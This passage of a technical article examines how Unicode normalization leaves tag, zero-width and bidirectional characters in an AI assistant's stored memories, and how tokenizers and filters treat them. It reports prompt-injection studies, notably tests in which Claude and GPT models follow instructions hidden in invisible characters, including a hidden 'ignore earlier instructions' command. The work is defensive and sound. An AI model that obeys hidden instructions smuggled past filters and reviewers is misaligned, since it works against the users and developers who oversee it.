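An assistant might wrap each retrieved memory in a pair of tags in angle brackets. The extractor finds no tag in a page with full-width brackets, but folding could turn those brackets into ASCII ones and form a tag that closes the wrapper early. Any check for markup characters therefore has to run on the folded text. Dürst warns that normalization interacts with escaping as well as with markup. If the software escapes ASCII angle brackets before folding, the brackets that folding produces are left unescaped.

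Slashes also need care because NFKC can introduce them. The reference page *U+2100 "℀" Account Of Unicode Character* shows that this symbol decomposes into "a/c", with an ordinary slash. An extra slash in a web address can change where the host name ends, so software that folds an address after checking it may connect to a different site from the one it approved. Fractions are safer in this respect because ½ produces the fraction slash U+2044, which NFKC does not convert any further.

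Folding also makes some text much longer. NFC expands text by at most a factor of three, but the Unicode Consortium gives worst cases for NFKC and NFKD of 11 times in UTF-8 and 18 times in UTF-16 or UTF-32. Both worst cases come from ﷺ (U+FDFA), a single character for the Arabic phrase of blessing that follows the name of Muhammad.

| Character | After NFKC | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
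| ﷺ U+FDFA | the whole phrase, with spaces | 1 → 18 | 3 → 33 |
| ﷻ U+FDFB | a shorter phrase of praise | 1 → 8 | 3 → 15 |
| ㌖ U+3316 | キロメートル (kilometre) | 1 → 6 | 3 → 18 |
| ½ U+00BD | 1⁄2 | 1 → 3 | 2 → 5 |
| ﬃ U+FB03 | ffi | 1 → 3 | 3 → 3 |

A field that accepts 500 characters could therefore grow to 9,000 if someone filled it with ﷺ. Normal prose grows by very little.

### Where to apply NFKC, if anywhere

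Folding the stored copy is the simplest design. The filter, the index and the model all work on the same string, so an entry cannot pass inspection in one form and reach the model in another. That may be enough for a store of short entries from a narrow domain, such as place names. But folding discards the original. If the veterinary practice discovers the problem with doses a year later, it cannot tell which of its entries with "105" originally contained 10⁵.

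The opposite choice is to store NFC without compatibility folding. This suits a collection of scientific papers, where superscripts and mathematical letters carry meaning and few people are trying to get past a word filter. But the deny-list then misses the bold and full-width spellings of "password", and searches miss text written with ligatures or full-width digits.

For general memory, it is probably best to store the text in NFC and compute an NFKC comparison key beside it. The deny-list and the keyword index use the key, while the model reads the NFC copy, which keeps the superscript in "10⁵ units". Dürst recommends storing the mapped form of a string and possibly keeping a display form too, citing the Windows file system, which ignores case when it compares names but preserves the original capitals. An assistant's memory needs both forms for the same reason, though keeping both takes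 some extra storage.

"10⁵ units" and "105 units" have the same NFKC key, so a program that deletes entries with matching keys as duplicates would discard one of two different doses. Checks for exact duplicates should compare the NFC text instead. The shared key does little harm in search, because a query for 105 also returns the 10⁵ entry with its exponent intact.

Character positions can also differ between the key and the stored copy, because folding expands ligatures and fractions. If the filter finds "password" at the fortieth character of the key, the word may start somewhere else in the stored copy. Software that blanks out the word needs a record of which stored character produced each character of the key. Holding back the whole entry avoids this problem. The stored copy keeps its unusual letters, so the model will still receive 𝐩𝐚𝐬𝐬𝐰𝐨𝐫𝐝 in bold from any entry the filter lets through.

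Folding the saved value itself makes more sense for names and identifiers. The Unicode Consortium prefers NFKC for identifiers and says that software can apply the K forms more freely where the set of permitted characters is small. *Use SASLprep to normalize passwords for SCRAM authentication* (Linnakangas, 2017) added a preparation step to the PostgreSQL database's login procedure that includes converting passwords to NFKC. The system only compares passwords, so a lost superscript does not mislead a reader. The same is true of the account name or tag under which an assistant files a memory, but not of a supplier's name that the assistant will later print on a letter.

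For identifiers, software can also reject variant characters instead of converting them. Dürst traces a shift from converting to rejecting in the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for domain names with non-ASCII letters. The 2003 version folded case and applied NFKC. The 2008 version moved such mappings outside the specification, required names to be in NFC and lower case already, and permitted a much narrower set of characters. Rejection lets the user see that something was unusual, but it would be too strict for ordinary notes, which may legitimately contain almost any character.

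A program can also fold only some of the classes. Using the labels in UnicodeData.txt, it can fold `<wide>` and `<narrow>` characters and leave `<super>`, `<sub>` and `<fraction>` alone, so that "１４ days" becomes "14 days" and "10⁵" stays intact. PRECIS, a later framework from the same task force for preparing user names, passwords and nicknames, includes a width mapping of this kind. Folding only width leaves bold and circled characters unchanged unless the developer adds `<font>` and `<circle>`, and adding `<font>` merges ℝ with R again. Width folding also turns full-width brackets into ASCII ones. A custom selection lacks the guarantees of a standard form, so the developer has to normalize the result to NFC and test that a second pass changes nothing.

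## Why tag characters, zero-width characters and bidirectional controls survive

A developer can fold every class of compatibility character, and the zero width space and the tag characters will still be in the Pavé note. Normalization changes a character only in these circumstances:

- The character has a decomposition mapping of a kind that the form uses.
- The character has a combining class (ccc) above zero and stands in the wrong order beside another mark.
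- The character can join with a neighbour to make a single character. This applies only to NFC and NFKC.

Most invisible characters meet none of these conditions. Three lines from UnicodeData.txt show the difference:

```
200B;ZERO WIDTH SPACE;Cf;0;BN;;;;;N;;;;;
00A0;NO-BREAK SPACE;Zs;0;CS;<noBreak> 0020;;;;N;NON-BREAKING SPACE;;;;
3164;HANGUL FILLER;Lo;0;L;<compat> 1160;;;;N;HANGUL CAVITY FILLER;;;;
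```

The third field is the general category, Unicode's broad classification of characters. Cf means a format character, Zs a space and Lo a letter without upper and lower case. The fourth field, the ccc, is zero in all three lines, so normalization never moves any of these characters. The sixth field holds the mapping and is empty for the zero width space. According to the Unicode Consortium's guide to the character database (2026), an empty field here means the default value, which is no mapping.

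Normalization joins two characters only if the pair is a third character's canonical mapping, and no canonical mapping in the file contains a zero-width character, a tag character, a bidirectional control or a variation selector.

The Unicode Consortium calls a code point stable under a normalization form if that form never affects it, whatever text surrounds it. A code point can be unchanged in one string and still not be stable. NFC leaves ă unchanged on its own, for example, but turns ă followed by an ogonek (a small hook below the letter) into ą followed by a separate breve. The zero width space is stable under all four forms, so normalization never removes it.

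Unassigned code points also pass through, because by default they have a ccc of zero and no mapping. They include the unassigned positions in the tag range, U+E0000 and U+E0002 to U+E001F.

### What the invisible characters are for

**Tag characters** are U+E0001 and U+E0020 to U+E007F. Unicode introduced them in 2001 so that plain text could carry labels, such as the language of a passage, where no markup was available. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, their use for language tagging is deprecated. They are still used in a few emoji, such as the flag of Scotland, which is a black flag followed by a short run of tag characters. Unicode never removes a character from the standard, so a text cleaner still has to handle tag characters despite the deprecation.

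All the assigned tag characters have category Cf, a ccc of zero and no mapping. Only their names link them to ASCII. If tag letters had compatibility mappings to ASCII, as full-width letters do, NFKC would turn hidden text into visible text. The 40 tag characters at the end of the Pavé note take 160 bytes in UTF-8, both before and after NFC or NFKC.

**Zero-width characters** do several unrelated jobs. The Unicode Consortium intends the zero width space, U+200B, to mark where a word or line may break in languages that do not put visible spaces between words, such as Thai and Khmer. The word joiner, U+2060, prevents a line break, for example between "base" and the plus sign in "base+delta". U+FEFF did the same job until Unicode 3.2, but its main role is as a byte order mark, a signature at the start of a file that tells software how the text is encoded. A decoder may drop a U+FEFF at the start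 of a file and leave one in the middle.

The zero width non-joiner, U+200C, separates letters that would normally connect, as in Persian, and the zero width joiner, U+200D, signals that letters should connect more closely. Both affect the shapes of letters, but neither affects where words or lines break.

All five have category Cf, a ccc of zero and no mapping. *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, a blog post by paultendo on disguised user names, includes a worked example of "admin" with a zero width space between the d and the m. NFKC doesn't change the name, and the database treats it as different from "admin". The building firm's deny-list also misses "password" if the word contains a zero width space.

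**Bidirectional controls** are the twelve characters U+061C, U+200E, U+200F, U+202A to U+202E and U+2066 to U+2069. Software stores Arabic and Hebrew in reading order, and a display algorithm works out which parts run from right to left. In an Arabic sentence that ends with "C++", the algorithm may put the plus signs on the wrong side of the C, and an invisible left-to-right mark (U+200E) after them fixes this. Other controls isolate a stretch of text so that it does not affect the order of the text around it. The overrides, U+202D and U+202E, force every character after them to run in one direction.

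Bidirectional controls also have category Cf, a ccc of zero and no mapping. Normalization works on the stored order and the display algorithm runs later, so neither affects the other. paultendo describes Trojan Source, an attack disclosed by Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson in 2021 that uses these controls to make source code appear in a different order from the one the compiler reads. A person who reviews a memory entry on screen faces the same problem.

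**Variation selectors** number 256 in two ranges, U+FE00 to U+FE0F and U+E0100 to U+E01EF, plus four for Mongolian. They preserve unusual forms of Chinese characters and distinguish between versions of an emoji. U+FE0F is for the colour version and U+FE0E is for the black-and-white one.

Variation selectors are nonspacing marks (category Mn). Normalization can reorder most such marks because their canonical combining class (ccc) is above zero. Every variation selector has a ccc of zero, as Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) note in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, a proposal for Unicode 18.0, so it stays next to the character it modifies. The proposal also requires that the character before a selector not split or join during normalization. If a selector followed é, for example, NFD would split the letter into an e and an accent, and the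 selector would then follow the accent instead of the whole letter.

This table shows what happens to these classes and to some others that people often confuse with them.

| Class | Code points | After NFC | After NFKC | Default-ignorable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | U+E0001, U+E0020–U+E007F | unchanged | unchanged | yes |
| Zero-width characters | U+200B–U+200D, U+2060, U+FEFF | unchanged | unchanged | yes |
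| Bidirectional controls | U+061C, U+200E, U+200F, U+202A–U+202E, U+2066–U+2069 | unchanged | unchanged | yes |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00–U+FE0F, U+E0100–U+E01EF, U+180B–U+180D, U+180F | unchanged | unchanged | yes |
| Invisible mathematical operators | U+2061–U+2064 | unchanged | unchanged | yes |
| Soft hyphen | U+00AD | unchanged | unchanged | yes |
| Combining grapheme joiner | U+034F | unchanged | unchanged | yes |
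| Hangul fillers for building syllables | U+115F, U+1160 | unchanged | unchanged | yes |
| Hangul filler, half-width Hangul filler | U+3164, U+FFA0 | unchanged | U+1160 | yes |
| En quad, em quad | U+2000, U+2001 | U+2002, U+2003 | ordinary space | no |
| Other special spaces | U+00A0, U+2002–U+200A, U+202F, U+205F, U+3000 | unchanged | ordinary space | no |
| Ogham space mark | U+1680 | unchanged | unchanged | no |
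| Line and paragraph separators | U+2028, U+2029 | unchanged | unchanged | no |
| Interlinear annotation characters | U+FFF9–U+FFFB | unchanged | unchanged | no |
| Private-use characters | U+E000–U+F8FF, U+F0000–U+FFFFD, U+100000–U+10FFFD | unchanged | unchanged | no |
| Control codes | U+0000–U+001F, U+007F–U+009F | unchanged | unchanged | no |
| Blank braille pattern | U+2800 | unchanged | unchanged | no |

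### Characters that behave unexpectedly

NFKC replaces the Hangul filler, U+3164, with another invisible filler, U+1160. U+3164 comes from an older Korean standard, where it stood for a missing part of a syllable. Unicode put it in a block of Korean letters that exist for compatibility with that standard and gave it a compatibility mapping, as it did for the letters around it. The half-width version, U+FFA0, maps to U+3164 and from there to U+1160.

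NFKC replaces the Hangul filler U+3164, which people often use to make a blank name on social media, with U+1160. A filter that blocks U+3164 but not U+1160 will therefore miss the character if it runs after NFKC. Both fillers have category Lo, so a test that accepts any letter will accept them. In practice, many fonts draw U+3164 as a blank gap instead of nothing.

The Unicode Consortium gives the example of "therapist" with a soft hyphen after "ther", which normally looks the same as the plain word. NFKC keeps the soft hyphen because it has no mapping, so a search for "therapist" that compares code points will miss the word. Text from web pages and typeset documents may contain many soft hyphens left by hyphenation software.

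Normalization has to keep the combining grapheme joiner, U+034F, because writers insert it to preserve the order of combining marks, and deleting it would lose that order. Like the variation selectors, it has category Mn and a canonical combining class of zero. Despite its name, it does not join anything, and it is a different character from the zero width joiner.

Whether normalization changes a special space depends on the character's mapping. The no-break space (U+00A0) and the word joiner both prevent a line break, but NFKC changes only the no-break space, because it is a variant of the ordinary space and the word joiner has no plain version. Even NFC changes the en quad and em quad, which are canonical duplicates of the en space and em space. The Ogham space mark, from an early medieval Irish script, has no mapping, probably because many fonts draw it as a visible line.

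The Unicode Consortium originally classified the zero width space as a space, but later moved it to the format characters to make clear that its function is to control line breaking. It also lacks the White_Space property, so a function that trims white space from the ends of an entry will usually leave it there. Despite its name, it may show as a visible gap when software spreads letters out to fill a line.

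### The default-ignorable property and its limits

Unicode's general category does not separate visible characters from invisible ones. Invisible characters include format characters, marks and letters, and a few format characters are visible. A separate property, Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, identifies code points that display software should ignore unless it explicitly supports them.

The Unicode Consortium's FAQ *Display of Unsupported Characters* recommends that software show a missing glyph, such as an empty box, for any character it cannot draw, except white space and default-ignorable characters. An old phone shows a box for a new emoji it does not support, which tells the user that something is there, but it should show nothing for an unsupported tag character. *localedata* (Bertholet, 2024), a proposed correction to the GNU C library's list of zero-width characters, relies on the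 same rule to decide which characters belong on the list.

DerivedCoreProperties.txt lists about 4,170 code points with the Default_Ignorable_Code_Point property, and 4,096 of them form the range U+E0000 to U+E0FFF. Unicode has assigned only 337 code points in that range, the tag characters and most of the variation selectors, and has reserved the rest for future characters that should be invisible by default. The other code points with the property are scattered over small ranges. Of the roughly 400 assigned characters that have it, about 260 are marks, about 140 are format characters and four are Hangul fillers. NFC changes none of them. NFKC changes only two of the Hangul fillers, U+3164 and U+FFA0, and turns both into a third, U+1160.

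A filter that deletes every format character (category Cf) misses all the variation selectors, the combining grapheme joiner and the fillers. It also deletes some visible characters, such as the Arabic number sign, U+0600, which is drawn underneath the digits that follow it. Developers may choose such a filter because their tools make it easy. Python's standard `unicodedata` module, for example, reports the general category but not the default-ignorable property.

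The rule that produces the list is roughly this:

```
Other_Default_Ignorable_Code_Point
+ format characters (Cf)
+ variation selectors
- white space
- interlinear annotation characters
- Egyptian hieroglyph format controls
- visible format characters such as U+0600
```

The version 5.2 rule that Davis (2011) discussed on a mailing list already made an exception for the interlinear annotation characters. Davis stressed that the rule is only informative and may change. The Unicode Consortium treats the published list as definitive and advises developers not to rebuild it from the rule. It gives a similar warning about the rule's first component, Other_Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, which has a similar name but is listed in a different file. That property contains only the exceptions, such as the fillers and the unassigned ranges, so a filter built on it by mistake would leave in every zero-width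 character, bidirectional control and assigned tag character.

The property's scope has also changed. In version 3.2 of the standard, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Character Database* included control codes in the property and described it as covering characters that software should ignore in processing. The current description refers to rendering (display) instead. The property therefore gives a filter or a model no reason to disregard these characters.

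Several kinds of character are not default-ignorable even though a reader may not see them. A cleaner that deletes exactly the default-ignorable characters, as the skeleton algorithm does in its comparison key, leaves them in the text.

Interlinear annotation characters separate a word from a short gloss on it, such as the small pronunciation guides in some Japanese text. They are probably exceptions because the gloss would run into the main text if software ignored them. The characters themselves are often invisible on screen.

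The 137,468 private-use characters have no meaning in the standard, and organisations can assign their own. A company might use one for its logo, with a font that draws it. In another font the same character appears as a box or sometimes a blank.

The control codes are 65 code points that Unicode took over from older standards. The Unicode Consortium specifies a meaning for ten of them, including the tab and the line feed, and leaves the others to the application. Normalization does not change any of the 65, and two can mislead a reviewer. Some programs written in C treat U+0000 as the end of the text, so they may show only what comes before it. U+001B, the escape character, starts sequences that a terminal interprets as commands, such as moving the cursor or changing the colour, so a reviewer who prints an entry directly to a terminal may not see what the system stored.

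The blank braille pattern, U+2800, is a braille cell with no raised dots. Unicode classifies it as a symbol, since blank cells are part of braille text. It is neither white space nor default-ignorable, so most tests for invisible characters don't detect it, even though it looks like a gap.

### Why normalization keeps them

The Unicode Consortium says that the K forms, which include NFKC, remove "many formatting distinctions". The phrase refers to differences in how a character looks, such as superscript or full-width. It doesn't cover format characters, which are separate characters with their own functions, though a developer might assume it does.

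Deleting these characters would also break NFC's main guarantee, because it would give the same form to strings that are not canonically equivalent. In one Persian example from the Unicode Consortium, the same six letters mean "names of" without a zero width non-joiner and "a letter" with one. If NFC deleted the non-joiner, a memory store that normalized its entries would lose the difference between the two words. The same applies to bidirectional controls, which change what a reader sees, and to variation selectors, which preserve the unusual form of a family name.

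The argument is weaker for NFKC, which discards distinctions that matter. But NFKC replaces characters with plainer equivalents, and nothing in UnicodeData.txt maps a character to an empty string. NFKC turns a superscript 2 into a 2, but it leaves a zero width space in place because that character has no plainer equivalent.

The Consortium cannot add such mappings now, because its stability policy forbids changing how existing characters normalize. So upgrading to a newer Unicode library will never make NFC or NFKC remove these characters.

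The Consortium has therefore turned to display. Freytag and colleagues wrote their proposal after outside specifications included plans to use variation selectors to attach invisible data to plain text. They define a "misplaced" default-ignorable character as one in a position where it has no reasonable interpretation. Examples are a variation selector at the start of a line, a second selector straight after the first, a tag character outside a valid emoji flag, and two zero width joiners in a row. Under the proposal, software should show a misplaced character as a missing glyph, because such hidden text can be used in attacks, including prompt injection, where text from an outside source gives a model instructions. The recommendations in Unicode 18.0 concern the same misuse. They may help a person who looks at the Pavé note in up-to-date software, but they do not change the stored copy.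 A normalizer applies the same rules to a misplaced character as to a correctly placed one.

Unlike NFKC, NFKC_Casefold deletes some invisible characters. The Unicode Consortium designed it for comparing identifiers without regard to case. It combines NFKC with case folding, which reduces upper and lower case to one form, and it maps default-ignorable characters to an empty string. The soft hyphen's entry in the data file, for example, has an empty result field. Documentation may call both operations "NFKC", so a reviewer should check which one a library applies. NFKC_Casefold would remove the zero width space and the tag characters from the Pavé note, but it would also turn "Pay" into "pay" and "m²" into "m2". Its output is therefore suitable for a comparison key but not for the stored copy. It also leaves characters that are not default-ignorable, such as a blank braille pattern or an escape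 character.

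## What models and search indexes do with the characters that remain

A reader does not see the tag characters in the Pavé note because fonts draw nothing for them. A language model does not use fonts. Its tokenizer, a program that converts the stored code points into numbers, can give an invisible character its own numbers just as it does a letter.

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports a test of the 235 code points that Unicode classifies as control or format characters. Researchers displayed them in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, and kept 130 as invisible. The others either drew something, like the Arabic number sign, or changed the layout, like the right-to-left override. The researchers warn that invisibility can depend on context, so 130 is only a guide. The test left out variation selectors and Hangul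 fillers, which Unicode puts in other categories.

### From code points to tokens

A tokenizer cuts text into pieces called tokens and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses that number to pick a vector (a list of numbers) and calculates only with the vectors. Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary from a large sample of text, so a common word becomes one token, while rare words are split into several.

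Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite* that many tokenizers also reserve tokens for all 256 possible bytes. This feature, known as byte fallback, lets a tokenizer represent any character, even one that never appeared in its sample. The 160 bytes of tag characters in the Pavé note can therefore become up to 160 tokens, or fewer if the vocabulary has single tokens for some byte sequences. The visible note has only 46 characters, so a token count far above what the visible text needs is an easily checked warning sign.

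The 14 tokenizers come from well-known models, and Altıntaş and colleagues list how each one treats Unicode:

| Tokenizer | Normalization | Zero-width characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama-3.2, Gemma-2, Phi-3, BLOOM, Tekken, Comma | none | kept as tokens |
| Qwen-3, Aya | NFC | kept as tokens |
| TokenMonster | NFD | kept as tokens |
| ByT5 | none | kept as three bytes |
| mBERT | none | replaced or removed |
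| XGLM | NFKC | replaced or removed |

Twelve of the 14 pass zero-width characters on to the model. A tokenizer that does not normalize can also encode the two spellings of é as different tokens, so the model receives different input for "café" depending on which spelling the text uses. Storing text in NFC removes that difference.

XGLM's tokenizer applies NFKC, so a model that uses it receives 10⁵ as 105, even if the memory store kept the exponent. A developer who stores NFC text to protect such quantities therefore needs to know how the answering model's tokenizer normalizes text.

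### Tokenizers and embedding models that clean the text first

SentencePiece is a widely used library for building tokenizers. According to its documentation page *Use custom normalization rule*, the default rule is `nmt_nfkc`, which is NFKC with some extra treatment of spaces. Developers can also choose plain NFKC, either version with case folding, or no normalization. They can supply their own table of replacements, in which an empty replacement deletes the character. According to the same page, the library does not implement NFKC completely.

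SentencePiece stores the chosen normalization rule in the model file and applies it whenever someone uses the model. The assistant's own code doesn't show the rule, so a reviewer has to inspect the model file or run test strings through the model.

Hugging Face's *Normalizers* documents the cleaning steps in another popular library, including Nmt, which it describes as equivalent to SentencePiece's original preprocessing for machine translation. In the code in docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.23.1*, Nmt deletes most ASCII control codes and replaces U+200B to U+200F and U+FEFF with ordinary spaces. It leaves the soft hyphen, the word joiner, the common variation selectors and the bidirectional overrides unchanged. Its list of replacements appears to end at U+FFFD, below the tag range, so tag characters probably pass through too.

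Replacing a character with a space instead of deleting it can split a word. "Password" with a zero width space in the middle becomes "pass word", and a Persian word that needs a zero width non-joiner becomes two words. The documentation does not always match the code. Hugging Face's example for Nmt shows U+0000 turning into a space, but the code in version 0.23.1 neither replaces nor deletes it.

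BERT is an older language model from Google, and many embedding models are based on it. Hugging Face's version of BERT's cleaning step removes control characters, turns white space into ordinary spaces and puts spaces around Chinese characters. By default it also converts text to lower case and, when it does so, strips accents, so "Pavé" becomes "pave". Accent stripping probably also removes variation selectors, because Unicode classifies them as nonspacing marks, like most accents.

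Here "control characters" could mean only Unicode's 65 control codes, or it could also include format characters, such as the zero width space and the tag characters. The comments in *tokenizers 0.22.2* on docs.rs use the term without defining it. Altıntaş and colleagues list zero-width characters as replaced or removed for mBERT, the multilingual version of BERT, which suggests that the step covers format characters.

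TensorFlow's *text.FastBertNormalizer*, another version of the same step, replaces control characters with spaces instead of removing them. If both libraries count the zero width space as a control character, "password" with one hidden after "pass" becomes "pass word" in TensorFlow and "password" in the other library. The two results have different tokens and therefore different embeddings, so a firm that builds its index with one library and converts queries with the other may get worse matches without any error message.

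### One entry, several strings

Suppose that the building firm stores the Pavé note in NFC and deletes nothing. Each component then works on its own version of the text:

| Component | Supplier's name | "m²" | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering model, tokenizer without normalization | P, Cyrillic а, zero width space, v, é | m² | kept |
| Embedding model, NFKC and the Nmt step | Pа vé | m2 | probably kept |
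| Embedding model, Hugging Face's BERT step | pаve | m² | probably removed |
| Embedding model, TensorFlow's BERT step with lower case | pа ve | m² | probably replaced by spaces |
| Keyword index, NFKC only | P, Cyrillic а, zero width space, v, é | m2 | kept |

The design in the last row is realistic, since the full-text search engine Groonga has a filter, *TokenFilterNFKC150*, that folds tokens with NFKC as of Unicode 15.0. None of the five versions turns the Cyrillic а into a Latin a.

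These differences weaken any check that uses a different model from the one that answers. A firm might train a BERT-type classifier to flag suspicious entries. If the classifier's cleaning step removes the tag characters, the classifier processes only "Pavé sells tile by the m². Pay within 14 days." and passes the entry, but the answering model still receives the tag characters. The filter should therefore inspect the code points of the stored copy before any tokenizer changes them.

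### What happens to search

In a keyword index, the result depends on where the tokenizer splits the text into words. Wikimedia keeps a task list of how its search tokenizers for different languages handle invisible characters. Its Hebrew tokenizer splits a word at a soft hyphen, a zero width joiner or non-joiner, and several bidirectional controls. Nori, for Korean, splits at the joiner and at directional marks. Of its two Japanese tokenizers, Sudachi splits at soft hyphens and joiners, and Kuromoji does not split at a zero width space, although that character is meant to mark a word boundary. Another tokenizer on the list creates empty tokens from such characters.

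A search for "password" can fail in two ways when the stored word contains an invisible character. If the tokenizer splits at that character, the index holds "pass" and "word". If it keeps the character, the index holds a nine-character word. The software usually treats queries and entries the same way, but that does not help because the person searching types no invisible characters.

Some search systems compare trigrams, which are runs of three characters, so that they can tolerate small spelling differences. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of programs that detect AI-written text, inserting invisible zero-width characters reduced the trigram similarity between each altered text and its original to 0.000. Removing those characters, replacing look-alike letters and applying NFKC raised the similarity to 0.999 and restored 97% of the documents byte for byte. The other 3%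 differed only because NFKC had also changed characters in the original.

The same study tested a detector that relies on the probability a language model assigns to a text. With zero-width characters present, it wrongly flagged human writing as AI-generated 98.5% of the time. After cleaning, the rate fell to 1.0%. The experiment did not involve retrieval, but it shows that invisible characters can greatly change a model's calculations while the page looks the same.

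For embedding search, the closest measurements concern visible errors. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tests embedding models on queries with small changes, such as a typo in one keyword. Under character-level noise, DIVER and ReasonEmbed, two models designed for reasoning-heavy searches, lost roughly 27% of their performance on MS MARCO, a standard set of web search questions. The common embedding model BGE-M3 lost about as much. Some other models built on large language models lost less, and the researchers suggest, but don't claim to have proved, that training on large amounts of messy web text helps.

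*OCR Hinders RAG* (2024) examines errors in the documents rather than the queries. OCR is software that reads text from images, and RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) means answering from a retrieval store. As errors in the text went from mild to severe, performance fell by nearly 50% for most retrievers and language models. Both BM25, a standard formula for ranking keyword matches, and the embedding model BGE-M3 declined. An embedding index therefore may not make up for a keyword index that misses damaged text.

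These percentages cannot serve as estimates for invisible characters, because a typo changes one visible letter, while a zero-width space may disappear in the embedding model's cleaning step or break a word into unfamiliar pieces. A developer can measure the effect by embedding an entry with and without the characters and comparing how each version ranks for typical queries.

### How stray characters affect a model's answers

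Once a search retrieves an entry, the answering model still has to interpret it. Altıntaş and colleagues tested their models, which have about a billion parameters each, on simple multiple-choice questions and on altered copies of the same questions. They measured the relative drop in accuracy:

drop = (accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered copies) / accuracy on originals

A drop of 0.24 means that a model with 80% accuracy falls to about 61%. These are the averages over the 14 models:

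| Alteration | Average drop | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs in English | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.28 |
| Zero-width characters in Farsi | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.38 |
| Zero-width characters in Chinese | −0.01 | −0.14 to 0.13 |
| Styled Unicode characters in English | 0.53 | 0.11 to 0.61 |

The researchers think Farsi (Persian) is affected most because a misplaced invisible character can disturb word boundaries and the joining of letters. Cleaning in the tokenizer does not fully explain the differences between models. mBERT, which replaces or removes zero-width characters, had the smallest drop in Farsi at 0.09. But XGLM does the same and dropped by 0.19, while BLOOM keeps the characters and dropped by 0.17. Each language has only 40 original questions, so one question changes the score by 2.5 percentage points and small gaps mean little.

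Styled characters, such as bold or circled letters, did much more damage. XGLM lost only 0.11 because its tokenizer folds them with NFKC. An unfolded NFC copy keeps these characters, so text in mathematical bold is harder for most models to use. Folding only the `<font>` and `<circle>` classes would reduce this problem.

Larger models may cope better, though perhaps not by much. Altıntaş and colleagues trained versions with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and found average drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22 across all kinds of alteration. They report only modest improvements for commercial-scale models.

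### Whether models act on hidden text

The experiments above treat invisible characters as noise, but *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether models follow instructions written in them. In each of 30 trivia questions, Graves hid an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, so a model's answer would show whether it had followed the instruction.

Each question had four versions that hid an instruction in zero-width characters and four that hid it in tag characters. The system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions to the model, gave no hint in the first version, mentioned in the second that certain code points carried a hidden instruction, and fully explained in the third how to decode them. The fourth combined the full explanation with a more forceful hidden command to ignore earlier instructions. A control with no hidden text brought the total to nine versions of each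 question and 270 cases per run.

Graves ran five models with and without a tool that executes Python code, and graded 8,308 outputs. The compliance rate is the share of outputs that contain the hidden answer and not the visible one:

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
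| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool matters because it lets a model write a short program that decodes the characters, which is much easier than recognising them directly. Graves reports that responses that followed the hidden text typically contained such code. A log of tool calls can therefore reveal the problem afterward.

These rates average all the hint levels, so they overstate the danger from a web page whose author cannot edit the system prompt. With no hint and no tool, compliance was at most 1.1% for every model. With the tool but no hint, it was between 0% and 11%. The highest rates, from 69% to 100%, all came from prompts that contained hints. Graves interprets the results with hints as measuring what the models can do, and the results without hints as measuring what they do spontaneously.

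For a stored memory, even a low rate can add up. If an entry has a probability p of affecting each conversation that retrieves it, and the conversations are independent, the probability that it affects at least one of n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an entry has a 1.1% chance of taking effect each time the assistant retrieves it, it has about a 20% chance of taking effect at least once in 20 conversations. At 11%, the chance is about 90%. Both rates are the top of their ranges, and real conversations are unlikely to be independent, so the figures only illustrate why a rate that looks negligible for one web page may matter in memory.

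Models from the two companies responded to different characters. With the tool and hints, GPT-5.2 followed zero-width text in 69% to 70% of cases and tag characters almost never. Claude Opus 4 followed tag characters in 100% of cases and zero-width text in 48% to 68%. Graves suspects differences in tokenizers or training data but did not inspect the vocabularies. A filter that removes only tag characters would have given GPT-5.2 almost no protection, and a firm that changes its model provider may need to filter different characters.

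Two of Graves's comparisons need care. The paper reports that the forceful command reduced compliance for Claude Opus 4, from 32.0% to 23.9%, and raised it for Claude Sonnet 4, from 43.7% to 59.6%. But the overall rates fit only if the figure for the milder wording averages all three hint levels, including the one with no hint, where compliance was low, while the forceful wording always came with a full explanation. Some or all of Sonnet's apparent increase may therefore come from that explanation. The paper also labels its ranking of models by compliance "tools ON", although the numbers, including Sonnet's 47.4%, match the average of the results with tools on and off.

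The hidden instructions were harmless requests for a wrong trivia answer, and the test did not involve memory or multi-turn conversation. The grading was also somewhat noisy, and accuracy on control questions ranged from 62% to 90%, partly because wordy answers caused errors in the automatic matching. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at decoding, refusing or both.

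Based on the tool results, a memory writer without a code tool is probably much less likely to decode hidden text and save it in plain letters. It rarely needs to run code to summarize a web page, so a developer may be able to leave the tool out.

### Documented cases

Public examples of invisible text in assistants are mostly demonstrations. Graves cites the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who showed in 2024 that tag characters could carry hidden instructions into Microsoft Copilot, enabling data theft through hidden links. The attack targeted the prompt, not a memory store.

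Some coding assistants keep standing instructions in a project's text files, which influence each new session much as a saved memory would. Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools for AI applications, published an interactive simulation in which ordinary-looking project files contain hidden instructions. It also offers a scanner for `.txt`, `.md` and `.mdc` files. The `.mdc` format is used for these standing instructions.

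The security company Trend Micro advises developers who collect documents for an AI application's knowledge database to filter out any that contain invisible characters. This would exclude many harmless documents, including ordinary Persian text, and Trend Micro does not base this advice on a reported incident in such a database.

There seems to be no confirmed public case of invisible characters in an assistant's long-term memory. Attackers may not need them, since Pulipaka and colleagues succeeded with ordinary wording. Such a case would also be easy to miss, because a page that lists saved memories would not normally show the characters. An investigator would have to examine the code points of old entries, and an assistant that rewrites its memories may have discarded the original characters.

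## Deleting invisible characters without breaking legitimate text

A cleaner that removes the characters normalization leaves needs a rule for choosing them. Developers have four obvious choices, and each fails on some ordinary text:
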